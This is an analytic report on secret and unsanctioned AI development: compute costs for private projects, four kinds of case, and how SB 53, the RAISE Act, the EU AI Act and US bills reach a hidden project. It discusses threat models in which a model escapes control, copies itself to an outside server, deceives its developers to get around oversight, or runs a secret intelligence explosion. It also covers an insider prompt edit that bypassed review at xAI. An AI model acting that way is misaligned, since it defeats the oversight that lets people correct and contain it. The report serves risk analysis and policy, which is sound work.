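# Secret and Unsanctioned AI Development for Personal Advantage: How to Judge the Risk and Respond

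## What counts as secret or unsanctioned AI development

Secret AI development is AI work that its developers hide from the public and from regulators. Unsanctioned AI development is AI work that breaks the law or lacks permission from the organisation whose computers, money or models it uses. The two often overlap, but a company can build a system in complete secrecy without breaking any rule, and an employee can make unauthorised changes to a chatbot that millions of people are watching.

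Secret or unsanctioned AI development matters more as AI systems become able to do things that are very valuable to one person, such as inventing products, breaking into computers or doing scientific research. Someone rich enough might want a powerful system for private ends, such as a fortune, political power or a treatment for ageing, and might prefer to keep it secret. This would not obviously be more dangerous than a famous company having the same system, because a capable AI system is a hazard whoever controls it, and famous companies also make mistakes and keep secrets.

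### Basic terms

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. To train it, software repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. The resulting weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model or train it further, which usually costs far less than training one from scratch.

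Developers measure the computing power this takes, called compute, in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per weight for every token (a word or part of one) of training text. So a model with 100 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens of text needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that practical rate, training would take about 95 years on one chip or five weeks on a thousand. Analysts often convert other hardware into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same work.

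Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues the goals its developers intended, within the limits they set. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, describes several ways a system can be misaligned. It may pick up goals that nobody intended, or it may hold the intended goals only until its circumstances change. The essay also counts a system as misaligned if it works exactly as its creators wished but they were selfish or careless about risk. This last case would be easy to overlook in a large company, but it matters a lot for a project with a single sponsor, meaning the person or small group who pays for the work, controls it and expects to gain from it.

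Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no agreed threshold. OpenAI's Charter describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. AI Futures Project uses a higher threshold, requiring a system to be as good as the best human at every cognitive job. Superintelligence usually means a system much better than the best humans in nearly every field.

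This vagueness has practical consequences. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day look back on it as the arrival of AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that outside evaluators were unpersuaded. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzle games, Astra scored 99.9% with special software that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% under the test's standard conditions. Outsiders could dispute the claim because they could test the model. If a project were hidden, no outsider could repeat its tests under standard conditions, and its sponsor might sincerely believe that a score like 99.9% showed it had built AGI.

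### Four kinds of case

The most familiar case is an unreleased model inside a known laboratory, meaning a developer whose existence and general purpose are public. Every model from such a developer starts out this way. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. It predicts that the most advanced systems will be used internally first and that some will never be released. One competitive reason is that a company may gain more by using its best model for AI research than by selling access to it.

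A company may also withhold a model for safety reasons. Live Science reported that OpenAI had abandoned the planned release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. But an unreleased model can still do harm when it is used inside the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff a model trained for very long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the existing pre-release tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access to it.

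An unreleased model can be well ahead of anything the public can use, and the clearest evidence comes from mathematics. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company began training a new internal model on 28 August 2026, six days before it launched GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presented the internal system's proof that the equations for the motion of fluids can break down in finite time, which settled a question that had stood for about 90 years. Yicai's *OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题* (2026) reported that, in a chart accompanying the announcement, the internal model's best pass rate on a selected set of open problems was close to 48%, nearly three times Astra's best.

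A huge budget could explain the fluid proof, which took 88 hours and as many as 10,000 AI agents working together, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Claims Solution To “Millennium Prize Math Problem” In Just 88 Hours* (2026). It explains the October release less well. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of results, all from an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and nearly every result came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium public service.

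Some of the results were major. One lowered the known exponent for matrix multiplication from about 2.37 to 2.25. This exponent describes how fast the work grows as the tables of numbers get bigger. Another was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about which approximations computers can find efficiently. In *New Math from OpenAI*, the blogger thezvi relayed an estimate that the release covered 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics.

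Two facts slightly reduce this lead. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. One commentator whom thezvi quotes had also already solved some of the same problems with agents running on public models, so the count of 372 overstates what only the internal model could do. The chart measures the gap better because it compares both models on the same problems, though OpenAI chose them.

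How long the lead lasted is just as important. AI Futures Project guesses that developers typically announce a leading capability three to nine months after it first exists. Here OpenAI made its first announcement within eleven days of the start of training, much sooner than that guess. It did not release the model as quickly. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still described the model as not public on 29 November, three months after training began. OpenAI also chose how soon to make the announcement. The company wrote that the model's progress had surprised its own mathematicians and that staff had then discussed how best to inform the field, a discussion that an owner with other plans could have skipped.

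An undisclosed project is AI development whose existence or capability its developers hide from the public and from regulators. A known laboratory would be running one if it hid its newest model's capabilities from both. A purer case is a private project that nobody outside it has heard of. Suppose a wealthy founder pays thirty engineers to build a system that designs drugs against ageing, intends to be its only beneficiary, and tells neither the public nor any regulator that it exists. This may be legal, depending partly on how each statute uses words like "deploy". Stix and colleagues found that such words could often cover use inside a company.

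The founder is hypothetical because the argument that such a project would be dangerous does not rest on a documented case of someone running a covert AI project for personal gain or a longer life. It rests on models of how sponsors would behave, analogies with past secret projects, and evidence from known laboratories, like the mathematics above. This evidence doesn't settle whether anyone has run such a project. Claims about how one would go should therefore be treated as less certain than claims about OpenAI or its rivals, which publish some information.

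Unsanctioned work by an insider, by contrast, has a real example. Grok is a chatbot from the company xAI that answers questions in public on the social network X. In May 2025 it began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into its replies. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduced xAI's explanation that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt, the standing written instructions that the model receives with each user's question, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. xAI said the change, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, violated its policies.

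The company said that its review process for such changes "was circumvented", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It promised extra checks and began publishing Grok's prompts. It did not reveal who had made the change, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*, so the motive is also unknown. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) describes an earlier case, from February 2025, in which an xAI co-founder blamed an employee for an unapproved prompt change that had made Grok suppress results saying that Elon Musk, xAI's owner, and Donald Trump spread misinformation.

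This is xAI's own account, and the company had an obvious interest in blaming a rogue individual. If it is accurate, though, the episode shows how little unsanctioned work can require. Whoever did it changed a widely used system's answers with a few sentences of text and almost no compute, without training anything or touching the weights. The change came to light so fast because the public was using Grok. Far fewer people would have been able to notice the same edit to a model deployed internally.

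The last kind is a covert project that breaks a ban or treaty. Suppose a group of states agree that nobody on their territory may train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, and a company in one of them secretly trains a larger one. Unlike the founder with the ageing drugs, this company is breaking an explicit prohibition, and other parties are holding back on the understanding that everyone else is too. The breach therefore does damage beyond any caused by the model itself, because other states that discover or even suspect it have a reason to abandon their own restraint. Much of the practical difficulty is verification, which means checking from outside that each party is keeping to the rule.

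### When a risk counts as distinct

People fear nearly all the same things from a public AI system as from a hidden one. A model that can break into a bank's computers can do so whether or not the public knows it exists. A risk is therefore distinct to secret or unsanctioned development if it would be absent or clearly smaller had someone built an equally capable system openly and with permission.

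In symbols, for a given harm and a system of capability *c*, the distinct part of the risk is

P(harm | *c*, hidden or unsanctioned) − P(harm | *c*, open and permitted).

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a system of a given capability has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe in a hidden project and a 2% chance in an open one. Secrecy then adds one percentage point, and the other two come from the technology, so quoting the full 3% as the danger of secret AI overstates the risk from secrecy. Secrecy can also lower the risk. If the main worry is that criminals will copy a model, a version nobody knows about might be safer than one with a million users.

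"Openly" does not have to mean releasing the weights. AI Futures Project, which argues against training AGI in secret, favours an arrangement in which the public knows what the latest systems can do, outside scientists can study them and criticise the developer's case for their safety, and terrorists still cannot get the weights. That is a fairer baseline than either public release of the weights or the large companies' current practices. By this standard, a known laboratory with an unreleased model is only partly open, and it carries some of the risks of secrecy in a milder form.

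The comparison also leaves out how likely the system is to exist. Holding capability fixed is the right way to isolate what secrecy adds, but a hidden project may never reach the capability of a public one. If no hidden project can reach a given level of capability, the distinct risk at that level matters little in practice, even if it is large.

If there is a difference, it probably comes from one of three things. The first is a lack of scrutiny, because fewer people look for faults and nobody independent can insist that they be fixed. The second is private motive, since a sponsor who stands to gain a fortune or an extra thirty years of life may expose other people to dangers those people would refuse. The third is concentrated control, where one person or a handful decide what a powerful system does and nobody can stop them.

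A lack of outside scrutiny, a private motive and concentrated control can occur separately, and they call for different remedies. The Grok edit escaped scrutiny before it took effect, but it gave its author no lasting control, and nobody has shown a private motive. A government ministry could break a treaty in secret, avoiding outside scrutiny, without any official expecting to get rich. A billionaire could fund research on ageing for entirely selfish reasons and still open it to scrutiny by publishing every safety test. A company can have its models thoroughly tested by outsiders and still answer to a single controlling shareholder. All three features are present in the hypothetical case of the founder with thirty engineers and a drug made for one person.

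## Estimating what a small private project could build

The danger from a hidden private project depends first on what its sponsor can afford to build. If a dangerous system costs a few hundred million dollars, a few thousand people in the world could pay for one themselves. If building one takes millions of chips, the unreleased models of known laboratories are the bigger worry.

### The price of a large training run

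A convenient size to price is 10²⁶ FLOP, which California uses in state law to define a frontier model. An H100 working at 40% of its peak performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the run needs

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

Ten thousand chips would take about 290 days to do this. Twenty thousand would take half as long for roughly the same total rent.

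At $2 per chip-hour the run would cost about $140 million, but rents in late 2026 were higher. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 and the median advertised rate was $3.53. The run would cost about $190 million at the first rate and $245 million at the second. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand price to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). At that price the run would cost $312 million, though a customer renting 10,000 chips for most of a year could presumably negotiate a lower rate.

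These figures cover a single successful run. A real project would also pay for staff, data, experiments and failed attempts. If those tripled the cost (a made-up but not extravagant multiple), the total would be roughly $570 million to $735 million, which is most of a billion-dollar fortune but only 6% or 7% of a ten-billion-dollar one.

Common estimates put GPT-4, the best public model of early 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The private run would be five times larger and would benefit from several years of better training methods, but it would still be far behind the current leaders. They don't publish their training compute, but estimates for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, are around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites a growth rate for frontier training compute of about five times a year. Extending that rate to December 2026 gives about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or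 fifty times the private run, though this crude extrapolation could easily be off by a factor of three.

### What makes it easier

The same money buys more AI every year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games at different dates, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model matched it for 0.04 cents a question. The decline is fastest when a level of performance is new, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

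Roodman and Bye measured the price of using AI, not of training it, so their result does not mean that a dangerous model will cost a thirteenth as much to build next year. If a private project needs $1 million of AI work for a task today, the same work might cost about $77,000 in a year. Training hardware improves more slowly. Heffernan cites a 49% annual rise in chip performance per dollar, which would cut the cost of the 10²⁶ FLOP run by about a third in a year. The real saving should be larger, because better training methods also reduce the FLOP needed for a given capability.

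Nils H. Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, objected that AI companies have been selling at a loss, so part of the price drop is a subsidy from investors. This matters more for a hidden project than for most customers, because a sponsor who runs everything on private hardware pays the full cost, without the subsidy that comes with buying access from a known laboratory.

A sponsor can also skip the big training run and start from an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that proprietary models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated the gap at 4.4 months, based on the length of task that models can complete, according to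 Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models and has some interest in reporting a small gap, but even Barry's larger estimate, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is well under a year.

Running the best open models takes a lot of hardware. Mozilla lists a setup of at least 64 AI chips for one of them, Kimi K3. The best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the leading closed model on the index Mozilla used. Most hobbyists could not afford 64 chips, but a wealthy sponsor easily could. If the chips were H100s, renting 64 of them around the clock would cost between $1.5 million and $2.5 million a year at the October prices, about a hundredth of the cost of the training run.

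AI can also do some of the work that would otherwise require staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents were much better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at launching them (35%), and OpenAI still describes people as central to the work.

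A small project that relies on AI agents has to pay for them. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Thirty engineers working 250 days a year would spend $18 million a year at the median rate and about $170 million at the higher one. A small staff therefore doesn't guarantee a small budget, because some of the money saved on salaries goes to compute.

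### What makes it harder

Even companies with far more money than a small private project have not reliably succeeded. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) puts the cost of developing a cutting-edge model in the billions and counts only five companies that have managed to spend that much. In its assessment, three of the five are not succeeding, including Meta, whose trouble it attributes to dysfunction and turnover among leaders. A private sponsor would compete for the same few people who know how to run a large training project, and a hidden one would have to recruit them without a public product or a published result to show.

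Chips can be scarce too. On-demand H100s sold out from February to April 2026, according to the price history in *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* by SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. The firm's *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in H100 rents. Conditions later eased for some buyers. IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* quotes Elon Musk, who was trying to rent chips in December, as saying that prices were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips but rising for large blocks with good networking. A 10²⁶ run needs a large block with good networking.

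A private project that buys its own chips still depends on a few suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and one makes the most advanced lithography machines. No private sponsor could build a substitute for that supply chain. A cluster of 10,000 H100s also draws about 10 megawatts, which is near the size at which satellites can reliably spot a data centre.

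The leading developers' scale also keeps growing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates in its list of findings, *Our latest work*, that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is over $100 million a day, so about two days' spending would pay for the private project's 290-day run. In the same quarter, the chip company Broadcom shipped custom AI processors equal to 2 million H100s, or 200 times the private cluster. Frontier models are also getting more expensive to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price has risen between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, as the models have grown and spent longer reasoning. So although a private project that aims for a fixed level of capability gets cheaper every year, one that tries to keep up with the frontier gets more expensive.

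### High-Flyer and DeepSeek

High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used machine learning to trade shares, built up AI computing capacity before most of the world noticed. It had reportedly bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, the generation before the H100, by the time the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The fund set up the AI company DeepSeek in 2023. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on several tests, and Nvidia's market value fell by nearly $600 billion in one day as investors reconsidered how much hardware good AI required.

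DeepSeek reported that the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, took 2.8 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. It noted that this excluded the cost of earlier research and experiments. The run used roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only a thirtieth of the 10²⁶ figure. High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s were too slow for a run of that larger size. An A100 does about a third of the work of an H100, so they would have needed around two and a half years.

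High-Flyer had talked publicly about its computing clusters, though, and DeepSeek published its models and methods. Most people outside China weren't paying attention to a hedge fund. The case is good evidence that a profitable private firm can pay for serious AI capacity without AI customers, and that a skilled team can get close to the leaders on much less compute, but it's weak evidence that anyone could do the same while actively keeping it secret. DeepSeek also benefited from a large research community, and its staff could build a reputation by publishing, which staff on a hidden project could not do.

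### Absolute and relative capability

Whether a project that is always behind can be dangerous depends on whether the danger comes from absolute or relative capability. Absolute capability is what a system can do, such as breaking into a particular piece of software or getting around its developers' controls. Relative capability is how much it can do compared with other people's systems. A model can gain absolute capability every month while losing relative capability, if everyone else's models improve faster.

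A model can cause some harms without matching the best models. In a controlled test described by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, an open-weight model called GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Barry places this model six to seven months behind the frontier in cyber skills, but it only had to break into browsers that had not been updated. Those browsers stay vulnerable even when better models exist elsewhere. Better models do help defenders find and fix holes sooner, so relative capability still makes some difference to misuse.

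A small project could also lose control of its system even if it always lagged behind the leading labs. A system can escape if it can outwit its own developers and their tools. The founder with thirty engineers would have only those thirty people and their tools to prevent an escape, however strong OpenAI's models were. After an escape, stronger models elsewhere might help to find and contain the system, so the lag would probably reduce the damage more than the chance of an escape.

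Overpowering other people is different because a project would normally need better AI than the government or large company it wants to defeat, or at least a way to act before its opponent could respond. If hidden projects always lag behind the frontier, most of this risk goes away. Some remains because a system six months behind the frontier could still be well ahead of anything available to the sponsor's target, such as a small country's government or a rival business.

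Lagging behind the leading companies would not necessarily deter a private sponsor. Someone who wants a treatment for ageing needs a system good enough to design one, and gains nothing from being first. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that open models small enough for a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. If that continues, a private sponsor will soon be able to obtain almost any capability the leading companies have today.

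### Could a small team have an intelligence explosion unnoticed?

The assumption that small projects will always lag could fail if there is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research and produce better AI systems, which then do the research faster. If this could happen on a modest number of chips, a small project that started the loop first might overtake everyone.

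A simple model shows when the loop would keep accelerating. Suppose that each doubling of cumulative research doubles the efficiency of AI software *r* times. Suppose also that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so software that is twice as efficient does research twice as fast. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^((1−*r*)/*r*) times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1.5, each takes about 21% less time, so if the first doubling took six months, the fifth would take about ten weeks. If *r* is 0.7, each takes 35% longer, and the fifth would take about 20 months. The loop therefore keeps accelerating only if *r* is above 1. Nobody knows the true value of *r* with much confidence, and the model makes small teams look more capable by ignoring the extra chips that experiments may need.

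In an essay, AI Futures Project argues that a secret intelligence explosion is feasible. It expects the leaders of an AGI project to try to keep the system quiet while using it to automate their research. Its main reason is that AGI would let the work proceed with fewer people than earlier secret projects, such as Dragonfly, Google's censored search engine for China, so fewer people might object or talk. Even if someone did speak up, the public might not believe them after hearing so many exaggerated claims about AI. AI Futures Project concedes that it would be wrong if training AGI turned out to be inherently hard to conceal, for instance because the system had to learn from millions of customers.

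Sceptics can answer that AI progress has mostly been gradual, and that the largest companies are likely to find any sudden gain first because they can use the same feedback loop with hundreds of times more chips. A hidden project also can't sell its best model or show it to outside investors, so it needs other funding. And AI can't yet do all the research. When Epoch AI tested six leading models on its own work in November 2026, none met the standard it sets for employees. An October Epoch AI article on whether AI can automate AI research is subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". But OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, so AI could become able to do all the research fairly soon.

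Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides are considering different projects. AI Futures Project has in mind a small group inside a leading company, which already has the chips, the staff and the income from older models. The sceptics' points about money and hardware hardly apply to such a group, but they are strong against a private team with 10,000 chips. That team could probably get ahead only if *r* were well above 1, experiments needed little compute, and it started the loop before companies with far more resources did.

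A small private project would have a better chance of catching up if the leading developers stopped. Suppose a treaty froze frontier training for a year while a private project six months behind kept improving at the leaders' old pace. It would catch up halfway through the year and finish six months ahead. That pace is doubtful, since a project that had relied on new open-weight releases would lose them if the freeze also covered their developers. But Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the compute needed for dangerous capabilities may fall over time, which would let more projects try to build them.

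## Checking which laws reach a project with no customers

Lawmakers wrote most rules on advanced AI with companies that release products in mind. Taking one example through each rule can show how they apply to a project that releases nothing.

Suppose the founder with thirty engineers, who wants a drug against ageing, trains a model with 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This would cost about $210 million to $270 million at October's rents. The project has no product, customers or revenue, and only the founder and the engineers use the model. The model is general and can read papers, write software and plan experiments. This matters because the two state laws below cover only foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can adapt to many kinds of task. A model trained only on protein data could use as much compute and still fall outside these laws.

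| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Compute test | Money test for the main duties | Who would receive filings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Same as California | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
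| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Strictest duties presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | None | European Commission |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Bill in the US Senate | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | None | Department of Energy |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the US House | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion, over three years | Department of Commerce |

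### California

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines two classes of developer. The copy in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as any person who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The founder's project would therefore be a frontier developer from the first day of training. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a run of 0.95 × 10²⁶ FLOP followed by 0.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP of further training would also exceed the threshold. The law is less clear about a sponsor who downloads someone else's model and adds a little training, because the definition refers to the compute that "the person has used".

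Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The founder's project has no revenue of its own, so its status depends on its affiliates, which include anyone who controls the project and any business under the same control. Two projects with the same model, staff and danger could therefore be classified differently. The project is probably not large if the founder sold a company years ago and now lives off minority shareholdings, but it is large if the founder still controls a supermarket chain with $2 billion in annual sales.

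A large project cannot lawfully stay hidden, because its developer must publish a framework on its website describing how it handles catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk roughly means a material risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. The framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its developer's oversight. It must also describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments before deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally". The law does not define "extensively".

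A large developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The office must restrict access to these summaries, which are exempt from public-records requests. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

If the project is not large, very little of this applies. A frontier developer of any size must publish a short transparency report before it deploys a model, but "deploy" means making the model available to a third party, which the founder never does. The project must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it complies if it makes no statements. It must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious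 injury.

Under the duty to report incidents, loss of control normally counts only if it causes death or injury. Suppose the model copied itself to an outside server and the engineers deleted the copy before it did any harm. The project would have to report this only if the model had deceived its developers to get around their controls, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. If the founder kept quiet about a reportable incident, the law's civil penalties would not apply, because they cover only large developers.

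So unless the founder controls a big business, the project may be breaking none of these laws. It can train and use its model in secret without filing anything, as long as nothing goes badly wrong. If something did, the state would have to learn of it from the project, from an employee (the law protects some employees from retaliation) or from a member of the public who noticed the damage.

California keeps no register of covered developers, as Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. California's law is not expressly limited to developers based in the state, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), but that helps little if the state doesn't know the project exists.

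### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, now closely matches SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) has the same compute and revenue tests as California's law and the same definition of a critical safety incident. Large developers must submit the same quarterly summaries, except that the state must agree to any other schedule. "Person" expressly includes an individual, so the law would cover a founder who owned the whole project without a company.

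The main addition is registration. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. If the developer is privately held, the statement must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did so in the past five years. The developer must renew the statement every two years, and the state publishes a list of the developers that have filed. This provision comes closest to identifying the sponsor of all those considered here.

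But it covers only large developers, so a founder without a big business need not register. A founder who controls one could still stay hidden and pay the penalty of $1,000 for each day without a statement, plus a share of the office's running costs. The daily charge comes to $365,000 a year, less than 0.2% of the $210 million spent on compute for the training run. Failing to publish the required framework could cost another $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Someone who could fund that training run would hardly be troubled by these sums, though they might worry a start-up.

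New York requires frontier developers of every size to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. As in California, the penalty for not reporting applies only to large developers. The law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

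The published list could help an outsider a little. If a known company with billions in revenue is obviously training frontier models in New York and isn't on the list, something is wrong. But an unknown company's absence proves nothing, because the company may have no revenue or no frontier model.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act has no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the founder's model used eleven times that amount. The provider of such a model has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model for systemic risks and reduce them, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents. If these duties applied to the founder, they would be by far the heaviest in the example.

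Whether the Act applies depends on the phrases "placing on the market" and "putting into service". The duties for general-purpose models apply when a provider places a model on the market, and the founder never sells or releases anything. The duties for AI systems, meaning a model together with the software around it, also apply when someone puts a system into service, which the Act defines to include supplying it for "own use".

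According to Recital 97, part of the explanatory text at the front of the Act, a model should count as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Most companies that use a model internally connect it to tools and data, which makes it part of a system. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would therefore cover most general-purpose models in operational use inside a company.

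That conclusion is more convincing for a known laboratory than for the founder. Recital 97 also states that the duties for models should not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to offering a product or service to others, provided that people's rights are not affected. This description would be hard to apply to a laboratory that uses an unreleased model to build its next commercial one, but it fits the founder, who has no product or customers, fairly well. A court could still decide otherwise, because recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but are not binding, and the limits of this exclusion are untested.

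The founder might also rely on an exemption for systems that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think it should cover models built for safety experiments, for example, but not AI that speeds up commercial model development. A private search for an ageing drug falls somewhere between these. It is scientific research, and nobody plans to sell the result, but its purpose is to treat one person.

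The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how providers can meet their duties. Signing is voluntary, and the developers of a hidden project presumably wouldn't sign. Signatories must assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But they must submit their most detailed document, the Model Report, only when they place a model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety processes and reports of serious incidents.

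If the founder's model were covered and the founder told nobody, the maximum fine would be €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a founder with no turnover could be fined up to €15 million. The Commission can also demand documents from a provider, but only if it knows the provider exists.

### Bills in Congress and federal pre-emption

As written, the US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would apply to the founder more directly than either state law. It covers anyone developing an advanced AI system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", with no exception for developers without revenue. Covered developers would have to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The founder could argue that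 a privately used research tool is not for use in commerce, though American courts have read that phrase broadly.

The bill is much weaker in practice. Its main enforcement tool is a ban on deploying a system that hasn't complied, and it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, which the founder doesn't want to do anyway. Kwon and Casper note that a company could break the duty to participate for years without detection, unless an insider spoke up or the company eventually released the system.

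A newer House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would not cover the founder, who meets neither of its thresholds for a large developer. A large developer must have had both more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past 36 months, counting its affiliates. The project has no revenue, and the rough budget in the previous section, including staff and failed runs, comes to less than $1 billion. The bill's definition of a critical safety incident is broader than those in the state laws because it includes any loss of control of a frontier model, whether or not anyone is hurt.

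Neither bill has become law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on the House bill after its referral to committees on 23 July, and both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two main sponsors, plans to rewrite it for the new Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers. The new version would add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Those rules would be relevant to a secret intelligence explosion if the thresholds covered the project running it.

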